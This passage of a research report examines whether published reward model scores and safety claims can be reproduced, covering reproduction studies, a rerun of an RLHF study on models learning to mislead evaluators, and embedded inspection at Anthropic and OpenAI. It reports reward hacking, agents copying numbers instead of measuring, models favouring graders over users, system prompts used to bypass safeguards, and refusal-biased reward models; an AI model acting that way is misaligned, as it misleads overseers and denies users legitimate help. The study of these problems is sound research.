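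A published score counted as reproduced if it fell inside the interval

$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left(2.78\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}},\ 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

where *x̄* is the average of the five measurements and *s* is their standard deviation. The first term allows for random variation between runs. The second sets a minimum tolerance of 1% of the score, even if all five measurements agree exactly.

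A correct reward model score could fail this test. In Lambert's batch-size experiment, the strong reward model got 76.4% of pairs right at a batch size of 1. If five people all got that score, the tolerance would be 0.76 points, so a published score of 77.6% from batches of 20 would count as a mismatch even though only the batch size differed.

| Outcome in ReproBridge | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
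| Published score inside the interval | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Experiment ran, published score outside the interval | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, broken dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

Published scores were reproduced for 85% of the 1,212 results whose experiments ran. This is much higher than SAI's figure, but the two measure different things because Wang and colleagues had excluded papers without usable files, their reproducers could repair the code, and they counted individual results instead of whole papers. They warn that their figure is not a reproduction rate for the conference.

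Four AI agents then tried to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. Working from the original code, the agents reproduced between 68% and 89% of them. With repaired code, a working software environment, launch scripts and a written guide, they reproduced between 91% and 95%. Many of the first failures therefore came from missing instructions or faulty code.

One of the repaired faults resembles the silent errors in reward model evaluation. The data loader released with a paper on shrinking neural networks gave all 10,000 test images the same class label. The evaluation still finished and produced a loss of 8.898. With the correct labels, the loss was 2.288, close to the published 2.303.

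Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 869 of the published scores from the original code, but an AI auditor rejected 173 of these matches for reasons such as copying a number instead of measuring it or computing the wrong statistic.

### RECLAIM and the comparison with retraining

RECLAIM, from September 2026, is the most useful of these studies for comparing released weights with retraining, because Salunkhe and colleagues grouped 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released. For each paper, they set in advance one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a compute limit. The result usually came from the least compute-intensive experiment that supports the main claim. Four AI agents each attempted every paper once. A language model graded the attempts from their logs and outputs, and accepted the agents' own verdicts only when the evidence supported them.

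The agents reproduced the chosen result in 73 of 400 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall:

| | Weights, code and data released | Code and data, no weights |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 34 | 33 |
| Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) |
| Correct procedure, score outside tolerance (all agents) | 24 of 136 (18%) | 37 of 132 (28%) |
| Wrong released file or model measured (all agents) | 18 of 136 (13%) | 9 of 132 (7%) |

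For the 33 papers without code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 4 results, and the best agent in that group, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 5.

The gap between 41% and 27% overstates the difference between the first two groups. With so few papers, chance could explain that gap, and for each of the other three agents the two groups' rates differed by at most nine points. Three of the four agents had a higher average grade on the papers that required retraining.

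The types of failure differed depending on whether the weights were available. Agents that followed the correct procedure missed the tolerance more often when they had to train a model, as expected if a new training run adds variation. Agents measured the wrong file more often when the weights were available. For seven papers, the released model card or configuration file contradicted a setting in the paper. These differences are suggestive, but the 268 attempts are not independent because all four agents attempted the same papers.

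Most of the failures probably reflect the agents' limits as well as the papers'. The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and they had no human reproductions for comparison. Someone with more patience or a stronger agent might reproduce many of the results these four agents failed to reproduce.

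ReproBridge does not provide enough information to compare the failure rates of evaluation-only results and other results. Wang and colleagues separate the two groups among the 1,029 results that were reproduced, but not among the 434 that were not, so neither group's failure rate can be calculated. A fair comparison would evaluate the released weights for a set of papers, then train new weights from the recipes in those same papers.

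### Released checkpoints in machine unlearning

The highest rate comes from a study that evaluated released checkpoints directly, as someone rerunning a reward model benchmark does. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers test an unlearned model by its accuracy on the removed data, the data they kept and a separate test set.

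In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) first checked whether they could reproduce the published accuracies from the checkpoints' weights. A checkpoint passed if all three accuracies were within 2 percentage points of the published values. In one collection of image classifiers, 71 of 72 checkpoints passed, and in another 42 of 50 did, for a combined rate of 93%.

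All eight failures in the second collection came from one unlearning method, SalUn. Shen and Li also examined 55 SalUn checkpoints trained on the CIFAR-10 image set. In 54 of them, only the accuracy on the removed data failed to match. A fault in loading the weights would have affected the other two accuracies too, so they concluded that the published evaluation had scored different items.

The 93% comes from two collections whose developers had documented their work unusually well, so it is not a general rate for released checkpoints. Shen and Li chose these collections because they could find no others with a table of scores that outsiders could check for each checkpoint. The 263 checkpoints in the paper's title are only those that passed the test, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The test's tolerance was also wide for reward model leaderboards, where more than seven models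 can fall within 2 points of each other.

Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which stores averages and variances computed from data alongside the trained weights. Developers rarely document these values. In the main part of their study, Shen and Li recomputed them from the data the developers had kept, without changing any weights. Accuracy on the removed data changed by more than 1.2 points in 47 of the 221 checkpoints they tested this way. For one model, the gap between accuracy on removed data and on test data rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points, exceeding the 5-point limit for successful unlearning.

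A published score can therefore reproduce exactly and still depend on an undocumented choice. This particular choice doesn't affect reward models built on current language models, because their normalization doesn't store such averages.

### Damaged outputs with a nearly unchanged score

A score can also come close to the original when the model's behaviour has changed completely. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation of three models on 421 programming problems. The models were the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it with further training, one rewarded for passing tests and the other for scoring well with a language model judge. The first run had saved 32 answers per problem, and for the second Fetanat generated 128 new answers per problem from the released checkpoints.

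| Model | Invalid code, first run | Invalid code, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 0.39% | 0.40% |
| Trained with tests | 0.42% | 63.04% |
| Trained with a judge | 0.42% | 66.90% |

Most of the invalid answers had an unmatched closing bracket, so Python could not run them. Yet the judge-trained model's score from a language model judge fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%.

The scoring rule hid much of the damage. The score, called Pass@32, estimates the chance that the judge accepts at least one of 32 answers to a problem. If a judge accepted each answer with a probability of only 10%, and the answers were independent, the chance would already be

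$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 97\%$$

The judge in this study was much more lenient and accepted 61% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers. Allowing more attempts hid the damage further. With 128 attempts, the judge scored the original model at 97.2% and the judge-trained model at 96.4%, while running the code against tests gave scores of 44.2% and 28.3%.

Fetanat could not find the cause because the records of the original model files and settings were incomplete. The original model loaded from a public repository and behaved normally, while the two trained models loaded from local folders, so a loading fault is possible. File hashes from the first run would have shown whether the weights were the same. A reward model benchmark gives each item only one attempt, so repeated attempts don't affect its score, although items that flip in opposite directions can still cancel out.

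### A sample of reward models

None of these studies sampled reward models, so they provide no estimate of the share of published reward model scores that fail to reproduce. The general results can't substitute for one because they range from 8% of papers at SAI to 93% of checkpoints in the unlearning audit, and much of that range comes from differences in what each study sampled and how it defined success.

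The closest figure for reward models is a by-product of *reWordBench*, in which two of ten leading models scored far below their published results on the unaltered test items. If the ten had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be 6% to 51%. But Wu and colleagues chose them because they were leading models, so the interval may not apply to reward models as a whole.

Public complaints would be an easy source of further cases. *ReproRepo* (2026) starts from complete lists of conference papers and collects the problems that users reported in the papers' GitHub repositories. A similar study could use the discussion pages of reward models on the Hub. This would reveal causes, but it would miss every mismatch that nobody noticed or reported, and a model that nobody had rerun would appear to have no problems.

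Measuring the rate directly would require a list of all reward models with a published RewardBench 2 score on a certain date. Researchers could draw 100 of them at random and rerun each one in two ways:

1. Follow only the model card, as an ordinary user would.
2. Use the developer's full command and software versions, asking the developer for them if necessary.

The difference between the two failure rates would show how many mismatches better instructions could prevent. The researchers should set the tolerance before they start, for example at half a point, and save the score of every answer to trace the causes of mismatches. They should also report models with missing weights or code that doesn't run as separate outcomes. Leaving these models out would make the failure rate look lower, and counting them as mismatches would treat models that couldn't be tested as if they had produced wrong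 scores.

If 20 of the 100 scores failed to reproduce, the 95% interval would be about 13% to 29%. The real uncertainty would be larger if many of the models came from a few developers, because models from one developer often share an evaluation script and therefore its mistakes, as SalUn's eight failures illustrate. Limiting the number of models from each developer could reduce this problem. The work should cost far less per model than SAI's reruns did per paper, since it involves no training and each reward model only scores a fixed set of answers.

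## Whether safety claims about preference models can be checked without full release

Rerunning a benchmark checks only one number, but safety researchers also make broader claims about preference models, such as that a model is free of a certain bias or that training with it makes a language model safer. Not all of these claims can be checked with the weights alone. A full release would include the weights, tokenizer, chat template, code, training data, intermediate checkpoints and per-item scores. Skywork's second series falls well short of this because its weights are public but its data is unpublished. In one widely cited case, though, a partial release was enough for outsiders to change how a safety result was interpreted.

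### The study of misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made language models better at convincing people of wrong answers without making the models right more often. A reward model learns from people's judgments, and people miss errors, so an answer that only looks right can earn as much reward as one that is right. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading behaviour on purpose, through special prompts, training data or rewards. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it also arises by accident under what they call "a standard RLHF pipeline".

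Wen and colleagues' first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The language model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. One reward model learned from people's ratings of such arguments, and another from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots. The second task was programming, where a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed its two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the language models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. 45 people judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

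| Reward in training | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The 7.4-point rise in their error rate with the general reward model is less certain. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions, so the rise is only about 1.7 standard errors if the judgments before and after training were independent.

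### What the rerun found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the study and began by rerunning its released code on the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They then tested the released checkpoint from before RLHF, which answered "B" 88.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the checkpoint favored one letter.

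A likely explanation is that the code cut each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, although the language model, Llama 2, can process 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

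Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story. This required a language model that accepts longer input, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had it reason before answering, and they rewrote the reward model's prompt to mark whether each quotation appears in the story.

| Setup | Story for the language model | Story for the reward model | Accuracy after training | Accuracy fell as reward rose |
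|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | First 482 tokens | None | About 50% | Yes |
| Corrected, Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Whole | Whole | 72%, from 49% | No |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Cut short | None | Little better than guessing | No |

In the ablation, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, so access to the story explains most of the improvement to 72%.

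In the ablation, the information was missing again, but accuracy no longer fell. This also undercuts Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, was "entirely due to" the missing information. The new language model or the new prompts must have prevented the drop, but they didn't test the two changes separately.

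The rerun's definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues claim that models become more convincing while accuracy stays about the same. A model that guesses with 50% accuracy and writes increasingly persuasive arguments would not count as reward hacking under this definition, but it would still mislead people.

### How far the correction reaches

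The rerun covers one of the study's three settings and uses no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues attribute these limits to a tight budget, because each corrected run took eight large GPUs about three days.

They did not retrain the programming model either. Length limits in its code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and stop every program at 384 tokens. Dense programs that fit the limit may be harder for people to check, but nobody has measured how much of the 18-point rise in accepted errors this explains. The programming result is therefore in doubt but not refuted.

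Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. Real evaluators have little time to check a long document, they said, so they used a reward model without access to the story to simulate flawed human supervision. They also argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a flawed reward does not make the resulting deception intentional, since they had neither prompted nor trained the model to deceive.

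This reply is partly convincing. A 5,000-token passage has about 3,750 words, so someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through a fifth of it in three minutes. But the evaluators had the passage and could look up a quotation, while the reward model had none of it. The paper presents this setup as standard and doesn't mention the missing story or the 482-token cut. Someone who read only the paper would have taken the reading experiments as evidence about ordinary RLHF, when they are better evidence about RLHF with a reward model that can't check facts.

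Outsiders could have this argument only because Wen and colleagues had released so much, including the checkpoint that showed the preference for "B" and the code that showed its cause. But the release did not include the code for training the starting models, so Chandna and colleagues had to write their own from a description.

### Which artifacts test which claim

The artifacts an outsider needs depend on the claim. The table takes four that a developer might make about a preference model.

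| Claim | Weights, evaluation code and test items | Training data | Training code and intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores 95% on a safety subset | Sufficient | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| It has no bias of a given kind | Can reveal the bias or limit its size | Helps find rare triggers | Help trace the cause |
| Its training data had no test items | Indirect evidence only | Necessary | Little help |
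| Language models trained with it behave safely | Insufficient | Helps explain the result | Necessary, with the starting language model |

### A score on a safety subset

A safety score is the easiest claim to check, since checking it requires only the rerun described in earlier sections. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has the highest Safety score among the leading models in the RewardBench 2 paper, at 96.9%. Anyone with the weights, the right attention code and the 450 test items can try to reproduce that score.

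For each Safety prompt, Malik and colleagues combined one response that declines the request with three that comply. In their example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is a refusal. A reward model that preferred refusals to every request could therefore score close to 100%, and would push a language model toward refusing harmless requests too. Detecting this requires a second test with harmless prompts. The original RewardBench includes such prompts, and the Beaver cost model scored 28.4% on them.

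How Malik and colleagues obtained the compliant responses may also make the subset easier. Most recent language models refused as the rubric required, so the researchers turned to a wider pool of models, including one with intentionally weak safeguards, and used system prompts to bypass the safeguards of others. A reward model might score some items correctly by detecting a weaker model's style, without assessing the request. Outsiders can check for such shortcuts only if they can read the items.

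### The absence of a bias

With a reward model's weights, an outsider can test for any bias they think of, but telling a bias from sound judgment often takes more than one model. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text written by the language model they were built from. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts and many reward models score the answers. If a reward model built on Llama ranks Llama's answers first, those answers may simply be the best, so the researchers compared how reward models built on different language models ranked the same answers.

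Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own model family somewhat higher than the other groups did. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons, which include answers from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. Malik and colleagues could not have separated these causes with a single released checkpoint. They needed some reward models with the same training data but different starting models, and others with the same starting model but different training data.

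A test that finds nothing still leaves some room for a bias. If a bias appears on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 977 clean trials, a tester could say with 95% confidence that the bias affects less than 0.31% of the kind of prompt tested. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. If the reward model gives a high score to any answer that mentions a particular company's product, for example, prompts about cooking and history might never reveal the bias. An outsider with the training data could search for comparisons in which the answer that mentioned the product was always preferred, then test the model on those cases.

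### No contamination

Outsiders could search the training data for Skywork's first reward model series for test prompts, but for the second series they had only an indirect test that Zhilin Wang ran with JudgeBench. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, he concludes that without the second series' data, there is no straightforward way to tell which of his explanations is right.

A search of the training data can prove overlap with the test set by finding one copied item, but finding none only makes overlap less likely, because the search can miss paraphrased items. The test items may also have been in the pretraining data of the language model that the developer started from. A developer who builds on Llama can't publish Meta's training data, so releasing everything the developer made would not rule this out. Outsiders can search the pretraining data only if the developer starts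 from a model whose data is public.

### A safe effect on the trained model

The claim that matters most for safety is about the language model that comes out of RLHF, and a benchmark score is a poor guide to it. In PPO training, the language model writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

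Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability of the answer under the language model being trained, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is its probability under the model that training started from. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The result therefore depends on the starting model, the prompts and *β* as well as the reward model.

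Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models in turn, using prompts from the Tulu comparisons and a *β* of 0.05. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, Tulu data included | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but intentionally bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
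| Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the weakest language models. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores did not usefully predict language model performance. The correlation, calculated from the published figures, is −0.26, and the best language model came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Across all 17 reward models the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the one that scored 6.1. A low benchmark score is a good warning, but the benchmark is little help in predicting how training will go with a high-scoring reward model.

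Two mismatches seem to be responsible. The Llama-based reward models differ in lineage, and the Skywork-only ones were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker penalty, with *β* at 0.0325, but the Llama-based reward models still lagged. They also point to earlier work on how widely a reward model's scores vary across one language model's answers. If all the answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, the algorithm has little to learn from, however accurately the reward model ranks them.

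These results concern performance, since the paper averages the nine tasks into one score. A language model could gain six points on that score and still become less safe. Each figure is also the best of several results, so it shows what a reward model can achieve with tuning rather than what a typical run will produce.

To check a claim of safe behaviour, an outsider would need the starting language model, the reward model, the prompts, the training code and settings, and the trained model. Intermediate checkpoints also matter because behaviour can change during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its joint work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions. Someone with only the final model can observe this behaviour but can't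 tell when it began or, without the reward model, whether the reward caused it.

### The case for withholding

Developers have three main reasons to keep some of these artifacts private. The first is misuse. If someone reverses the sign of its score, a reward model that recognizes harmful text can train a language model to write it. People could also use the weights to search for harmful answers that the reward model fails to penalize. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives usefulness to malicious actors as one reason the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

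Privacy is a reason to withhold training data in particular. Preference data often consists of real conversations, in which people mention their health, employers or families. Malik and colleagues obtained most of their RewardBench 2 prompts from users who had agreed to share them. A company that collected conversations from customers under other terms may have no right to publish them, and the writers can sometimes be recognized even after their names are removed.

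Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold material. Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Good preference data is also expensive to produce; Skywork, for example, spent months on human labelling.

None of these reasons covers every artifact. Privacy is no reason to withhold an evaluation command, a file hash or the scores on a public benchmark. The misuse argument applies mainly to weights, and it is weaker for a reward model that resembles the many already available for download. Commercial value could justify withholding almost anything, but withholding for that reason benefits the company without making anyone else safer.

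### The case for release

Open release allows people to find problems they weren't asked to look for. Chandna and colleagues were trying to extend the misleading-answers study, not audit it, when they noticed that a model kept answering with one letter and investigated. An auditor with a list of questions might have confirmed that the reward rose and accuracy fell, and stopped there.

Zhilin Wang adds an argument about incentives from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average gets worse. Wang fears the same for reward models. Developers who publish their training data can't easily game a benchmark because others would notice. Leaderboards rank them alongside developers who hide their data and can game it more easily. Honest developers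 may then give up on openness or on reward models altogether. The argument doesn't require that Skywork did anything wrong, only that readers can't tell whether it did.

### Private test sets

A private test set protects a benchmark from contamination without requiring developers to publish their data. The benchmark's maintainer keeps the items secret, runs each reward model and publishes the score. Wang names Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard as an example.

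A private test set addresses only one of the four claims, and only in part. A good score on unseen items shows that the reward model didn't get it by memorizing them, but not that its public benchmark scores were free of contamination. A private set also requires readers to trust its maintainer instead of the developer. Because they could read the items, Wu and colleagues discovered that every right answer in RewardBench's math section had the same format. If that section had been private, the flaw could have gone unnoticed.

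Test items are also hard to keep secret when testing the models that outsiders most need to test. If a company keeps its weights, the benchmark's maintainer has to send the items to the company's servers, where the company could record them. To prevent this, the company can give the maintainer the weights, or both sides can use a secure computer that neither fully controls. Even if the items stay secret, a developer who submits 20 versions and announces the best score benefits somewhat from luck, as with the best of several training runs. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this benefit.

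### Inspection at Anthropic

Companies can instead let selected outsiders see what they won't publish. For earlier models, outside testing mostly meant access to the language model. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4, and lists tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, deception and hacking ability. Such tests can show how a trained model behaves, but they don't include the reward model used to train it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint come too late, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before then, and that they miss risks that depend on the company's procedures.

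*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators would help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Taken literally, that includes reward models wherever they are part of the pipeline. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require redactions.

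In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

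That report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about its reward models, but it still shows how inspection differs from release. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers of the report have to rely on METR's. In the dispute over the misleading-answers study, readers can open the code, see the number 482 and decide for themselves whether it was a bug or a design choice.

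Gyges, writing before the access began, doubts that METR is independent enough for that role. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. These are reasons to be cautious about a favourable finding, but they matter less for an unfavourable one, which a friendly evaluator would have little motive to invent.

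### Inspection at OpenAI

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes rules for the scope of their work, a secure environment on site, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

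Two of the assessors have described projects that come close to reward models:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations after post-training |
| Closest point to the reward | Whether training gives models an incentive for subversion | Whether the evaluations capture reward hacking |

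Apollo Research doesn't name reward models among its four areas. But its first area, what training encourages, would be hard to study without looking at what earned a reward, so that work could extend to reward models if OpenAI grants access. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under, so readers should be able to tell whether it saw the reward signal or inferred the incentives from the models' behaviour.

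Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests that OpenAI runs on its language models. Reward hacking is a fault in the relation between a model and its reward, so a good test for it may expose a flaw in the reward. Such a test would not measure a reward model's preference accuracy or bias, or search the training data for test items.

Neither company's programme therefore checks reward model benchmark scores. Anyone who sees such a score for a private model still has to trust whoever reported it.

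### What inspectors could verify and publish

Inspection could be most useful for material that companies are least likely to release. An inspector with access to a company's preference data could search it for items from a public benchmark and publish the number of matches without revealing any conversations. Testing public weights cannot replace that search. Inspectors could also examine intermediate checkpoints that a company would never publish, or run bias tests that other researchers propose.

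A single team can still make mistakes, as the conflicting results in Hugging Face's reproduction event show. If only one team has access, its mistakes may go uncorrected because nobody else can repeat the test. Discussing METR's access, Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

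Inspectors of a private reward model could publish the same record that developers should publish with any score, including file hashes and per-item scores. Outsiders could then compare the results with those of open models, although they could not confirm the scores without access to the model. A second team that later gained access could use the record to repeat the run.
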